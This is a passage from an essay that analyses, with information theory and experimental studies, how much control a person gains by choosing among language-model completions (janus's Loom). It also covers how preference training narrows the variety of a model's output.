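with natural logarithms, so the result is in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). For n = 5 it comes to 0.81 nats, or 1.2 bits, about half of the 2.3 bits in log₂ 5.

A completion's rank u is the fraction of the model's completions that it beats. A random completion is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. The best of n random completions ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so choosing the best multiplies the probability of completions at rank u by nuⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of this factor, averaged over the completions the person chooses, is log n − (n − 1)/n.

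The factor reaches n only for the very best completions. When a person picks the best of five, a completion that beats 90 percent of the model's output becomes 3.3 times as likely, and a middling one becomes less than a third as likely. About a third of the time, the best of five is not in the top fifth of what the model can produce because, by chance, all five fall below that level.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which the person prefers. Drawing more outputs makes it nearly certain that the person can choose the preferred one, but this amounts to at most one bit, whereas the formula gives 5.2 bits at n = 100 and keeps growing. The formula is accurate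 when the same completion rarely comes up twice. For a prompt like "What is the capital of France?", it was well above the true figure even at about 20 completions, so a person choosing among near-identical completions has less influence than the formula suggests.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound differently, by treating the completions' ranks as random waiting times and the best completion as the longest wait. If n light bulbs fail at random, with an average life of one year, the last to fail lasts 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n years on average, which is 2.3 years for five bulbs and 5.2 for a hundred. If quality were distributed like the life of a bulb, the best of a hundred completions would be, on average, a little over twice as good as the best of five.

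The first few extra completions help the most. If someone draws n completions and then one more, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the best, so the best of the first n beats the extra one with probability n/(n + 1). Beirami and colleagues prove that this too is an upper bound, because completions can tie. For twelve completions, the bound is 92 percent. This makes the sharp improvement that janus noticed with the home-made web app more believable, since switching from the first completion to the best of twelve should have produced a large improvement.

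| Completions drawn (n) | Chance of getting a 5% feature | Ceiling, log₂ n | Best-of-n bound | Beats one fresh completion at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 bits | 0 bits | 50% |
| 2 | 10% | 1 bit | 0.3 bits | 67% |
| 5 | 23% | 2.3 bits | 1.2 bits | 83% |
| 20 | 64% | 4.3 bits | 3.0 bits | 95% |
| 100 | 99% | 6.6 bits | 5.2 bits | 99% |

janus's habit of not fixing the number beforehand also gets more out of the same reading. Suppose someone keeps drawing until a completion falls in the model's top fifth. That takes five draws on average, and by a formula of Beirami and colleagues the result beats a fresh completion 90 percent of the time, compared with at most 83 percent for the best of exactly five. The person stops early when the first draw is good and saves the effort for when the draws are bad.

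### Why short steps matter

Suppose someone wants a ten-paragraph story with ten features, one in each paragraph. Each feature appears with probability 1/2, independently of the others. A whole story has all ten with probability 1/2¹⁰, so a person who chooses among whole stories needs to generate 1,024 of them on average, or more than 10,000 paragraphs. A person who chooses one paragraph at a time needs two draws per feature on average, or about 20 paragraphs.

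Both people supply ten bits. Each extra bit from a single choice doubles the number of completions needed, while bits from separate choices add up.

Quality behaves in the same way. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a simplified model in which a text's score is built up from the scores of its parts. In this model, the number of whole texts a person must choose among to beat the average score by a given margin grows exponentially with the length of the texts. This is because the good and bad parts of a long text tend to even out, so most long texts score close to the average.

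For example, suppose each sentence has even odds of being good, and someone wants a text in which at least four-fifths of the sentences are good. About one in 18 drafts will meet that standard if the text is ten sentences long, one in 169 if it is 20 sentences, and about one in 11,000 if it is 40. But if the person picks each sentence from three completions, at least one of the three will be good seven times in eight, and a 40-sentence text will usually meet the standard after the person has read only 120 sentences.

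Experiments with automatic selection are also good evidence that choosing in short steps is more efficient. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) used 1,024 prompts and scored each response on whichever of several goals it served worst. Choosing among four continuations every 16 tokens scored better than choosing the best of 16 complete 256-token responses, and it required only a quarter as much generated text. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) found that choosing block by block reached the same scores with up to ten times fewer completions. Scoring models made the choices in both experiments, and a person tired from reading many paragraphs may not choose as consistently.

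Beirami and colleagues also prove that the bound on divergence grows in proportion to the number of choices. Choosing the best of five short completions ten times gives a bound of 11.7 bits and takes 50 completions in total. To reach the same bound with a single choice, a person would need to choose among about 9,000 full-length texts.

This explains janus's remark that any variable could be constrained, but only so many at once. In *Cyborgism* janus adds the qualification "for a given bandwidth of interaction", which can be measured as the number of bits per choice times the number of choices. As an invented example, suppose that a kind ghost, a Scottish keeper and short sentences appear independently in one completion in 4, one in 16 and one in 2. Selecting for them takes 2, 4 and 1 bits. A person who wants all three in the same paragraph needs 128 completions on average. Selecting for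 one feature at a time takes an average of 4, 16 and 2 completions, or 22 in total. With only five completions, the person has a 76 percent chance of getting a kind ghost, but a 4 percent chance of getting all three features at once.

The same reasoning shows how selection could have put rare ideas into an essay. Suppose the essay has 50 paragraphs and the person reads five completions of each. An idea with a one in 50 chance of appearing per completion will turn up about five times among the 250 completions, so the person can wait for a good version of it. An idea with a one in a million chance will almost certainly not turn up.

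But a person may be able to reach an idea that rare in stages. Suppose the essay has to turn to physics, then to quantum physics, then to measurement, and then compare measurement with sampling a word, and that each step has a one in 32 chance once the previous one is in the text. The chance of a single completion making all four steps is about one in a million, but a person who selects for one step at a time needs only 128 completions on average. I know of no better mathematical case for janus's claim. It holds only if such a path exists and the person recognizes each stage as progress, which is much easier for someone who already has the final idea in mind.

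### Early choices that close off later ones

A drawback of short steps is that someone choosing paragraph by paragraph has to pick each one before knowing what can follow it. Choosing among whole stories would let them see every ending before deciding.

Suppose the model offers two openings for the ghost story, one vivid and one plain. Suppose too that one in 50 completions of the vivid opening has a kind ghost, compared with one in three for the plain opening (these figures are also invented). Most people would keep the vivid opening, and would then need an average of 50 completions, rather than three, to get the ghost they wanted. If no continuation of the vivid opening has a kind ghost, they would never get one, however many they drew. The calculation with ten features avoided this problem only by assuming that the features were independent.

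A program that chooses block by block has the same difficulty, because it has to score unfinished text. Beirami and colleagues report an argument from *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* that such a score is meaningful only if it reflects the value of the complete text. A program can learn to estimate that value from many finished examples, while a person has to guess or look ahead.

The person can look ahead by drawing five continuations of each opening before choosing. The plain opening will produce at least one kind ghost 87 percent of the time, and the vivid one about 10 percent of the time. Those ten completions could save dozens later. Loom also keeps the rejected opening, so a person who gets stuck can go back to it, though they lose whatever they built in the meantime.

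### What compounding costs

Keeping a passage makes similar passages more likely, so sustaining a theme takes less selection as the text goes on. In another invented example, a theme first appears in one completion in 16. It appears in half of the completions after the person keeps one paragraph with the theme, and in nine out of ten after the person keeps two. Choosing the theme therefore takes 4 bits of selection the first time, 1 bit the second time and 0.15 bits the third time.

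Choosing the three paragraphs takes a little over 5 bits and about 19 completions in total. If the chance of getting the theme had stayed at one in 16, it would have taken 12 bits and 48 completions. Ten more paragraphs on the theme would add only 1.5 bits, as long as the chance stayed at nine in ten.

Only one completion in ten now lacks the theme, so getting a paragraph without it takes 3.3 bits of selection. This is why a mobile phone in a Victorian story is much easier to reject when it first appears than a page later.

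Compounding can also make a person feel more in control than they are. As their choices accumulate in the text, the model predicts their preferences from it, so more completions contain what they want. The person is then steering less, though their steering may seem to be getting more precise. Their early choices caused this, so they deserve some credit for the later paragraphs. But counting all thirteen paragraphs as separate acts of steering would exaggerate their control, since the first choice supplied 60 percent of the bits.

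### A few bits against a few hundred

A 100-word paragraph has about 130 tokens. If their surprisal averages 2.5 bits, a plausible figure for ordinary prose under a model like GPT-3, the paragraph has 325 bits. A person who chose it from five completions supplied 2.3 of those bits, or less than 1 percent, while a Dasher user, who selects every letter, supplies all of them. A single randomly sampled word can contribute more bits than that choice. At the fork in coloom's first text, the word "as" had a probability of about 2 percent, so drawing it at random contributed 5.6 bits.

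Typing supplies information much faster than choosing does. Reading five paragraphs of 100 words takes about two minutes. Someone typing 40 words a minute could enter 80 words in that time. Those words would have a surprisal of about 260 bits, more than a hundred times what the choice supplies. Few people compose that fast, but even at ten words a minute they would enter about 65 bits.

janus typed very little, but even a little typing can supply a lot of information, which weakens the claim that janus steered mainly by selection. If someone types half a sentence of eight tokens that the model didn't expect, at 4 bits each, they have supplied 32 bits, about as much as 14 choices among five completions. A session with a hundred choices and ten such half-sentences would contain more information from typing than from selection. janus could reply, often correctly, that much of the typed information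 is incidental wording, while a choice among completions directly concerns what the person cares about. But a half-sentence typed at a critical point can do the same.

A person who supplies 1 percent of the bits may have much more than 1 percent of the control, because bits measure how far a choice narrows the possibilities, regardless of whether anyone cares about the difference. If the odds are even, choosing whether the keeper survives the night supplies one bit, and so does choosing whether he "began" or "started" to climb the stairs. Most of the 325 bits in a paragraph come from choices like the second. A person who decides only the keeper's fate, but does so in every chapter, has a great deal of control over the story.

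Choosing among five versions of a paragraph can't give fine control over the whole paragraph. The choice supplies about 2.3 bits, and settling twenty independent features with even odds would take 20. A person can therefore get the "miraculous precision" that janus describes for one or two features at each choice, and for many features over a long text, but not for most of the details in any particular passage.

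If an author is whoever chose the words, the figures support those who deny that janus is the author. They don't show that the model chose the words instead, because the model gave each possible token a probability and a random draw then picked one.

A rough calculation separates the contributions of the model, chance and the person. If all of GPT-3's 50,000 or so tokens were equally likely, each would have a surprisal of 15.6 bits, and a 130-token paragraph about 2,030. The model's predictions reduce this to 325, so they account for about 1,700 bits. Chance accounts for nearly all of the remaining 325, and the person for 2.3. The starting point is arbitrary, and much of the model's share comes from spelling words correctly. But the random draws settled far more of the essay's details than janus did, and people who argue about whether janus or the model wrote it tend to forget them.

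### The dispute over discarded branches

Readers of curated text often want to know how much selection went into it. One reader of a story that janus made on Loom could have been "wildly impressed and mildly frightened", but couldn't tell how much of the effect came from people searching tirelessly for text that would provoke that reaction. The reader wanted a record of the branches considered, much as scientists should disclose how many hypotheses they tested.

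The commenter who suggested measuring the selection in lsusr's mock interview in bits also proposed a method. At every step, the user divides the model's possible outputs into two halves of equal probability, then either picks a half, which counts as one bit, or flips a coin to decide, which counts as zero. By the same logic, seeing three paragraphs and then either keeping one or going back to the previous position would count as two bits, because there are four options.

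The protocol rightly adds bits for the option of going back, so that failed attempts count towards the total. But the total can be too high. Someone who rejects three paragraphs, rejects three more, and keeps one of the next three is counted as contributing six bits, while choosing one from all nine side by side would have contributed at most 3.2. A sceptical reader may not mind, since overestimating the person's contribution at least doesn't give the model too much credit.

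janus usually published a count of bits with a story, according to a commenter on Scott Alexander's article about janus's work. Choosing one of four paragraphs counted as two bits, choosing one of the next four as another two, and so on. The commenter thought that the count for one story left out the text janus had typed, which could be a serious omission given how much information a few typed words can carry.

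Another commenter objected that these counts also leave out discarded searches. Suppose someone gets a decent result after 4 bits of selection, looks through hundreds of other sentences for something better, finds nothing, and publishes the original. The count is still 4 bits, but the commenter argued that the person has selected the text from at least a hundred options, which is more than 5 bits. The commenter compared this to scientists who test twenty colours of jelly bean and announce that the green ones cause cancer. The other nineteen tests matter even if the scientists tested green first.

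Adding up janus's bits along the published branch counts the completions rejected at each of its forks, but nothing from branches that the person explored and abandoned. Somebody defended the bits as a measure of the process because they count every choice among four, but this doesn't answer the objection.

Suppose the 4 bits come from two choices, each among four options, which is like choosing one of 16 texts. If the person then compares the result with 99 unselected alternatives, they have in effect chosen one of 115 texts, and the ceiling rises from 4 bits to 6.8. If each of the 99 alternatives also came from two choices among four, the person has chosen one of 100 texts that each required 4 bits of selection, and the ceiling is 10.6 bits. The objector's figure of more than 5 bits is therefore correct but conservative.

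The objector conceded that GPT-3 would have produced the original text without the extra search, but the failure of that search is evidence that the original run was lucky. If a hundred further attempts didn't match the text, then texts that good are rare, and someone else who used 4 bits of selection would probably get a worse one. A reader who assumes that the published number of bits is usually enough to get such a text will overestimate the model.

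Whether a discarded search should count depends on what the person would have done if it had succeeded. The scientists would have announced whichever colour gave a result, so all twenty tests count. Likewise, if a user would have swapped the original for anything better, the whole search counts. But if they had already settled on the original and kept exploring out of curiosity, nothing they found could have changed what they published, so the extra branches don't count. The objection is right about most searches, since people who keep looking usually want something better.

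For completions rejected before the person finds one they like, Beirami and colleagues provide a practical estimate. If the person accepts the Mth completion, the estimated cost in nats is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M − 1)

and zero if they accept the first. Accepting the fifth gives 3.0 bits and accepting the twentieth 5.1. A single estimate can be far off, but the average over many choices is correct, and the user only has to record how many times they pressed the button. The method doesn't cover searches that continue after a good completion has turned up.

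In a long text, discarded branches matter less than the dispute suggests. The longest branch of janus's 10,000-page tree took roughly a thousand choices. With five completions to choose from each time, those choices could contribute at most about 2,300 bits. The whole tree holds about 33 times as much text as that branch. Even if all of that text had been alternative completions at those thousand points, janus would have chosen among 33 each time, and the maximum would be about 5,000 bits. Both figures are far below the surprisal of the branch itself, which is about 325,000 bits at 325 bits a paragraph.

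## Experiments on what human selection achieves

Arithmetic gives an upper limit on what selection can achieve, and people may fall well below it. They get tired, skip good passages that begin badly, and disagree about what is good. To measure what their choices achieve, researchers have to compare selected texts with unselected ones.

### Picked poems against random ones

Köbis and Mossink (2020) made this comparison with poetry in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*. They gave GPT-2, the base model OpenAI released before GPT-3, the first two lines of poems by professionals such as Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse. GPT-2 generated several continuations of each. Some readers saw the continuation that the two researchers agreed was best, and others saw one drawn at random from the same batch. The model and the opening lines were the same for both groups, so any difference between them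 came from the selection.

In one test, 185 readers saw ten pairs of poems and could win €0.50 by identifying which poem was written by a human and which by GPT-2. They got an average of 6.55 pairs right when the GPT-2 poems were chosen at random, but only 5.37 when the researchers picked them, which was not clearly better than guessing. In another test, 384 readers chose the poem they preferred in each pair. They preferred the human poem 6.69 times out of ten against random GPT-2 poems, and 6.23 times against those the researchers had picked.

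Picking poems by hand therefore removed about three-quarters of the readers' advantage over guessing, but only about a quarter of the human poems' lead in popularity. A likely reason is that readers recognize the worst GPT-2 output by its loops and sudden changes of subject. Anyone can reject poems with these faults, but doing so doesn't add whatever made people prefer Angelou.

*The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), an experiment on Czech poetry, reviews earlier work and calls both differences small. That is fair for popularity, where the difference is about 0.3 standard deviations, but the difference in telling the poems apart is about 0.6, which researchers usually call medium.

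The popularity figures also show how much less selection helps when the selector and the readers have different tastes. Random GPT-2 poems beat the human poems with odds of 0.495, and picked ones with odds of 0.605. The ratio gives odds of 1.22 for a picked poem against a random one, so readers would prefer the picked poem about 55 percent of the time. Someone choosing by their own taste could prefer their pick to a random poem up to 67 percent of the time when choosing from two poems, and up to 83 percent when choosing from five. Most of the benefit seems to have been lost because the researchers' taste differed from the readers'. janus chose the passages in *Language Ex Machina* by personal taste and would have received the full benefit of every choice, while other readers may have received only part of it.

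Köbis and Mossink picked the poems themselves, having predicted that picking would help. Kyoto University's *人間とAI のコラボレーションは、より創造的なアートにつながる* ("Human–AI collaboration leads to more creative art", 2022) describes a haiku study by Jimpei Hitsuwari, Yoshiyuki Ueda and colleagues that avoided this problem. Three raters who were not among the participants scored haiku from a program developed at Hokkaido University. The researchers took 20 that these raters had scored highly and 20 at random, added haiku by human poets, and asked 385 people to judge how beautiful they were. The picked haiku scored highest, and the random ones scored about the same as the human ones.

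So selection still raised the ratings of a program whose average haiku already matched those of human poets. This is good evidence that selection can stay useful after a model reaches human level, at least for very short poems, where readers supply much of the meaning. It is weaker evidence that a program and a selector together can outdo poets, because the three raters didn't pick their favourites from the human haiku, which came from a *saijiki*, a reference book of seasonal words and poems. If they had, the ratings of the human haiku might have risen too. The raters and most of the participants were also amateurs, and experts might have picked different poems.

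Participants couldn't tell which haiku were written by humans, but gave lower scores to the ones they believed came from AI. Ueda calls this algorithm aversion in Kyoto University's *Basho in the machine* (2022), but people may also have assumed that poor haiku came from a machine. Köbis and Mossink tested more directly whether knowing the source affects readers' preferences, by telling half of the readers in their popularity test which poem was GPT-2's. It made almost no difference, as those who knew preferred the human poem 6.44 times out of ten, compared with 6.54 for those who didn't.

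### What picking adds when models are better

A newer test used poems that no human had selected. *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) describes how Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, for short poems in the style of ten poets, including Chaucer, Emily Dickinson and Sylvia Plath. They kept the first five for each poet, regardless of quality. Readers did slightly worse than chance at telling these from real poems by the same poet. Other readers rated a sample of the poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, originality and rhythm, and tended to prefer ChatGPT's. Machery describes AI poems as "more human than human" in Pitt Magazine's *If ChatGPT wrote this poem, would you like it more?* (2025).

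Davis, a computer scientist, read all fifty of ChatGPT's poems and found them staggeringly banal and easy to identify. His rule is to attribute a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas that rhyme in one of two simple patterns. The rule is right about 88 percent of the time, both for ChatGPT's poems and for the human ones. The participants could have used such a rule, but they were wrong about what machine poetry looks like. About 90 percent of them read poetry a few times a year or less. Porter and Machery suggest that readers liked ChatGPT's poems partly because they were easier to understand.

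A more recent model also passed without anyone selecting among its outputs. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) describes a workshop that developed a fictional poet called Naomi Efron. The researchers then had the model generate 30 poems from a plain request, and showed 50 humanities students and graduates six poems each, three of them by established human poets. Readers labelled the human poems as human 54 percent of the time and the model's poems as human 52 percent of the time. With 150 judgements of each kind, there could still be a difference of several percentage points, but selection could clearly add little if the aim is to fool readers.

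Picking can still help in other ways. Davis allowed one arguable exception to his verdict, a simple tale about a greedy merchant who repents. If one poem in fifty is interesting, a selector with Davis's standards would read fifty on average to find one. Someone with lower standards would accept the first or second. Better models should produce a higher proportion of interesting poems, so the same selector would need to read fewer. But picking helps less when the poems are alike, and a model can write better poems on average while making them more alike.

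A selector also has to know what to reject. One of ChatGPT's imitations of Chaucer consists of lines from the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. A selector who didn't recognize them might well pick that imitation as the best of the five instead of rejecting it.

Selection also can't add a feature that none of the outputs has. Smithsonian Magazine reported Porter's observation that Dickinson sometimes broke her rhyme scheme on purpose, while ChatGPT's imitations of her never did.

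The tests by Porter and Machery and in *Creating a digital poet* compared a model's poems with human ones, so they don't measure how much selection would have added. The best direct evidence for selection comes from older programs, short poems and single choices among finished works. janus made a long series of choices, each of which affected the next completions, so a gain of 5 percentage points from one choice could greatly underestimate the effect of a thousand.

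### Steering towards a target

Readers' preference for human-selected poems shows that selection can improve quality, but not that the selector can get the particular text they want, which is the more important part of janus's claim. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can do this with images and text.

They start by dividing a user's disappointment into two parts. Suppose we could score every output by how well it serves what the user wants. Then

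best possible score − score obtained = (best possible score − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − score obtained)

The first bracket is the producibility gap, the model's failure to produce what the user wants at all. The second is the steerability gap, the user's failure to get an output that the model can produce. For example, if a model can't write a convincing Scottish lighthouse keeper, no user can fix that by steering. If it succeeds in one of every thousand completions and the user gives up after fifty, the failure falls under the steerability gap.

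Vafa and colleagues measured the steerability gap alone by sampling an output from a model, showing it to a user as the goal, and asking the user to get the same model to reproduce it. The producibility gap was zero because the goal had come from the model. The goal was also set before the user started, which rules out the hindsight that makes janus's own report hard to assess.

In the main study, 277 people tried to reproduce 554 images using ten image models, rewriting their text prompts over five attempts at each image. Other people judged the results and found 60 percent of them unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

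Vafa and colleagues then checked how much of the users' progress came from understanding how to steer. They gave a language model a user's first prompt and asked for variations on it, without showing it the goal, and kept the resulting image most similar to the goal by an automatic measure. This blind procedure achieved 52 percent of the users' improvement with as many attempts as they had, and 87 percent with 20 attempts.

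The blind procedure resembles steering by selection. In both, one part of the process generates variations without information about the goal, and another part uses that information to choose among them. The result suggests that choosing well among undirected variations can replace much of the skill of giving instructions. However, an automatic measure made the choices here, rather than a person.

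**Steering images by choice.** In a separate study with 500 people, Vafa and colleagues had some users type one prompt and then steer by choice. The program repeatedly offered two altered versions of the current image, and the user took one or kept the current image. For some users, the size of the alterations was random. For others, the program varied it according to how far the session had gone and whether the user had just accepted or rejected a version. The researchers had trained this policy on a simulated user that always picked the version closest to the goal. The policy automates what contributors to *The Compleat Cybornaut* did by hand when they raised the temperature of a stuck story.

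The goals were either ordinary images or abstract tile patterns, which are hard to describe in words. An automatic score measured how similar the first and last images were to the goal.

| Method of steering | Ordinary images: ended closer | Average gain in similarity | Tile patterns: ended closer | Average gain in similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 55% | 0.025 | 56% | 0.029 |
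| Choosing, random alterations | 62% | 0.040 | 67% | 0.053 |
| Choosing, trained alterations | 74% | 0.053 | 71% | 0.072 |

Choosing beat rewriting on every measure, but with random alterations the advantage is less than two standard errors in each column, so it could be luck. With trained alterations, the advantage in average gain is more than two standard errors for both kinds of image. The results therefore depend on which alterations the program offers, as well as on the person's skill in choosing among them.

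The results support janus's view that people can recognize what they want more easily than they can describe it, but they fall well short of "miraculous precision". Even with the best method, more than a quarter of users ended up no closer to their goal than they had been after a single prompt. However, the users' choices could convey very little information. A choice among three images supplies at most 1.6 bits, so five rounds would supply no more than 8. A Loom user choosing among five completions at a time could exceed that total with the fourth choice.

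Image variants also differ from completions in that each one changes the whole picture slightly, so the user can keep improving what they already have. A completion adds new text after a passage and leaves the passage unchanged. Someone who has kept a nearly perfect paragraph on Loom can edit it, or go back and sample again, but can't ask a base model for two slightly different versions of it.

In the text study, 62 people tried to reproduce 118 news headlines that a language model had rewritten in a particular style. They saw the original headline and the rewritten one, and had five attempts to instruct the model to turn the first into the second. Their instructions could use words from the original headline but not from the rewritten one, so that they couldn't dictate the answer. All five models in the study, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were chat-tuned.

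Judges were very satisfied with the result 17 percent of the time. The last attempt was closer to the goal than the first in 47 percent of cases, so on average five attempts produced no detectable progress. The task was harder than ordinary writing, where people can type the phrase they want, because it banned words from the goal. janus worked under a similar, self-imposed restriction.

The text study shows that people steer text badly by instruction when they can't use the words they are aiming for. It doesn't show whether they would steer it better by selection, because no participant chose among several completions. The image results make it plausible that selection would work better for text, but they don't establish it, because people can compare three pictures at a glance, while comparing three paragraphs takes a minute or more.

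### Writers choosing among suggestions

People who write with a language model choose among its suggestions, though usually without a set target. *CoAuthor* (Lee, Liang and Yang, 2022) recorded 63 writers in 1,445 sessions with GPT-3. The writers started from a short prompt and could ask for a set of suggestions at any time, then take one, edit it, or ignore them all.

Lee and colleagues also varied how random the suggestions were, and one of their examples shows how strongly this affects a writer's options. A story begins with the 92nd little pig, who has built a house out of depleted uranium. With low randomness, GPT-3 repeatedly suggested that the pig build a little hut or shed beside the house, which left the writer little to choose between. With high randomness, it suggested that the pig might live in the basement or move a couple of miles away.

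*Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration* (2024), which uses the same recordings, reports that writers asked for suggestions 11.8 times per text on average and accepted one 72 percent of the time. If each request brought five suggestions, each with the same independent chance of being acceptable, that chance was about 23 percent. A writer would then need to see between four and five suggestions on average to find one worth keeping. janus reported usually needing fewer than five, which the crowd workers' behaviour makes quite believable.

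The same writers used selection far less than janus did. They typed about 73 percent of the finished text themselves. Assuming five suggestions per request, as before, the writer had six options each time (one of the five, or none), so each choice supplied at most 2.6 bits. All the choices in a text add up to about 30 bits, roughly what a person supplies by typing half a sentence that the model didn't expect. *CoAuthor* therefore mainly records people writing with occasional help, and its texts can't show what selection achieves alone.

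In *Choice Over Control*, Dang, Goller and colleagues (2023) compared choosing among GPT-3's suggestions with instructing it. They asked 129 people to write five short texts each, spending about five minutes per text. Depending on the version of the program, a writer saw no suggestions, one at a time, or three at a time. Some versions also had a box where the writer could tell GPT-3 what to suggest, without the instruction becoming part of the text.

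When people could either choose from three suggestions or write instructions, they preferred choosing. Writing instructions took effort because people had to learn how to phrase them and then return to the voice of their story. Those who wrote instructions mostly wanted inspiration, topics or facts.

People who received one suggestion at a time asked for it later in a sentence, and were less likely to ask at the beginning, than people who received three. Dang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that writers were using their own draft to guide the model. Someone who types "The keeper climbed the stairs because" has already determined much of what the suggestion will contain. Being able to give instructions also made people more likely to accept single suggestions, bringing the acceptance rate closer to that for sets of three.

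Typing, instructing and choosing seem to be partial substitutes. People who have several suggestions to choose from type less before asking for them, while people without that choice steer in other ways. This fits janus's experience of typing very little once a program could show a dozen completions at once. However, Dang and colleagues measured people's preferences and behavior, and people may prefer a method that steers imprecisely. Their suggestions also completed single sentences, whereas janus mostly chose among paragraphs.

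None of these writers had a tree of branches to explore. In a second study by Ocampo and colleagues, 25 people wrote with GPT-4o in a shared text editor. They had trouble seeing which changes the AI had made, and some asked for better version control and a revision history, much of which Loom's tree provides.

### An experiment with secret targets

An experiment could give 40 people each one of eight secret targets at random, such as "the ghost turns out to be kind" or "the keeper wrote the entries himself". Everyone would start from the same opening and base model, choose among five completions 20 times, and type nothing. Judges who don't know who had which target would then read each story and say which of the eight it fits best. This would test selection more generally than rerunning *Language Ex Machina* with different selectors, which would test only whether the ideas in it came from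 janus.

Judges who guessed would match five of the 40 stories to the right target on average. They would match 12 or more by luck fewer than three times in a thousand, so 12 or more matches would be strong evidence that selection can direct a text. Assigning the targets at random also guards against the possibility that the opening leads to kind ghosts no matter who is choosing, because only about five of the 40 people will have had that target.

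For one group of stories, dice rolls would determine the choices, to show how often each target turns up without steering. Another group of people should choose for quality alone, with no target. If their stories often ended with a kind ghost, that would mean choosing for quality favors that ending, and success with that target would be less impressive.

To test how precisely people can steer, some selectors would get three targets at once, such as a kind ghost, a Scottish keeper and a story told entirely in short sentences. Twenty choices among five completions provide at most 46 bits of information, which is plenty for three such features if people introduce them one after another. If judges could identify single targets but not combinations, selection would let people steer the text in a general direction, but not very precisely. Each selector would spend about 40 minutes reading.

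The image study by Vafa and colleagues comes closest to this design. The researchers gave users goals, had some of them steer by choosing, and scored the results with a measure that didn't depend on the users' opinions. They also used blind variation to estimate how much progress comes from chance, but only for prompts, not for choices. None of the text experiments here did all of this. The writers Lee and Dang studied chose among completions but had no target, and the people who tried to reproduce headlines had no completions to choose among.

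## Which models can be steered by selection

The training that turns a base model into a good assistant usually makes its completions more alike, so selectors in an experiment like that could choose well and still fail.

### What has to vary

Suppose the lighthouse story can end with a kind ghost, a cruel ghost, a mad keeper or a practical joke, and one model produces each ending a quarter of the time. Someone who draws five completions has a 76 percent chance of getting at least one kind ghost. Now suppose another model produces the mad keeper 97 percent of the time and each of the other endings 1 percent of the time. The chance of getting a kind ghost in five completions falls to 5 percent. All five completions end with the mad keeper 86 percent of the time, so choosing among them usually has no effect on the ending.

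The five completions might describe the mad keeper in very different words, so the person could still choose the best written one. But steering requires variety in the feature they care about, and varied wording is a poor guide to that. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, gave story prompts to Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developer published a copy from each stage of training. Between the base model and a finished version trained to reason before answering, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the score for differences in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone skimming five stories from the finished model could easily overestimate how much they differ in meaning.

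### How human preferences narrow a model's output

Many chat-tuned models learn from people's comparisons between pairs of answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace much of the narrowing to these comparisons:

1. When two answers are equally good, people tend to prefer the one that sounds more familiar.
2. A separate program, the reward model, learns to predict people's preferences, so it gives familiar answers slightly higher scores.
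3. Developers adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model.
4. The familiar answers were already the most probable ones under the base model, so the adjustment makes them more probable still.

*Verbalized Sampling* puts this into two formulas. The score an answer receives is

reward = quality + α × log(base probability)

where α is the strength of the preference for familiar text. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best the tuned model can do is to make each answer's probability proportional to

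(base probability)^γ × e^(quality/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. For example, if γ is 5, three equally good jokes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the base model have probabilities of about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01 after training. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 would have the same effect.

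To test whether people prefer familiar text, *Verbalized Sampling* uses 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful, and the estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. The raters may partly have been rewarding clearer writing, since equally correct answers can differ in clarity. A simpler reason to expect narrowing is that raters judge each answer on its own, so they don't penalize a model for telling every user the same joke.

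Training on example answers can also reduce a model's diversity. Developers usually do this before training on preference comparisons, and Karouzos and colleagues found that the loss depends heavily on the examples. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 learned from the answers of just two other models, and lost 62 percent of the base model's diversity at this stage and only another 4 percentage points at the preference stage. A version that learned from a wider range of sources lost 38 percent at the first stage and another 23 points at the second. Versions that skipped both stages and learned only from automatic rewards kept 93 percent.

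*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one cliché of AI fiction, "Elias/lighthouse", to 3,053 stories in the later training data of one open model.

### janus on mode collapse

In 2022 janus described the problem in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, using text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When janus asked it whether bugs are real, it gave nearly the same reply every time, that there is no one answer to the question. It often gave single tokens a probability above 99 percent. The base model, davinci, gave widely different replies. When janus asked for a random number up to 100, davinci's probabilities were fairly even, with a slight lean towards 42, while text-davinci-002 leaned heavily towards 97.

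Raising the temperature didn't help. At 1.4 the replies hardly changed, and at 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense. The gap between the favoured token and every other token was so large that a temperature high enough to bring back other sensible tokens also brought in senseless ones. This counts against the formula above as a complete explanation, because if the training only raised probabilities to a power, a higher temperature should roughly undo it.

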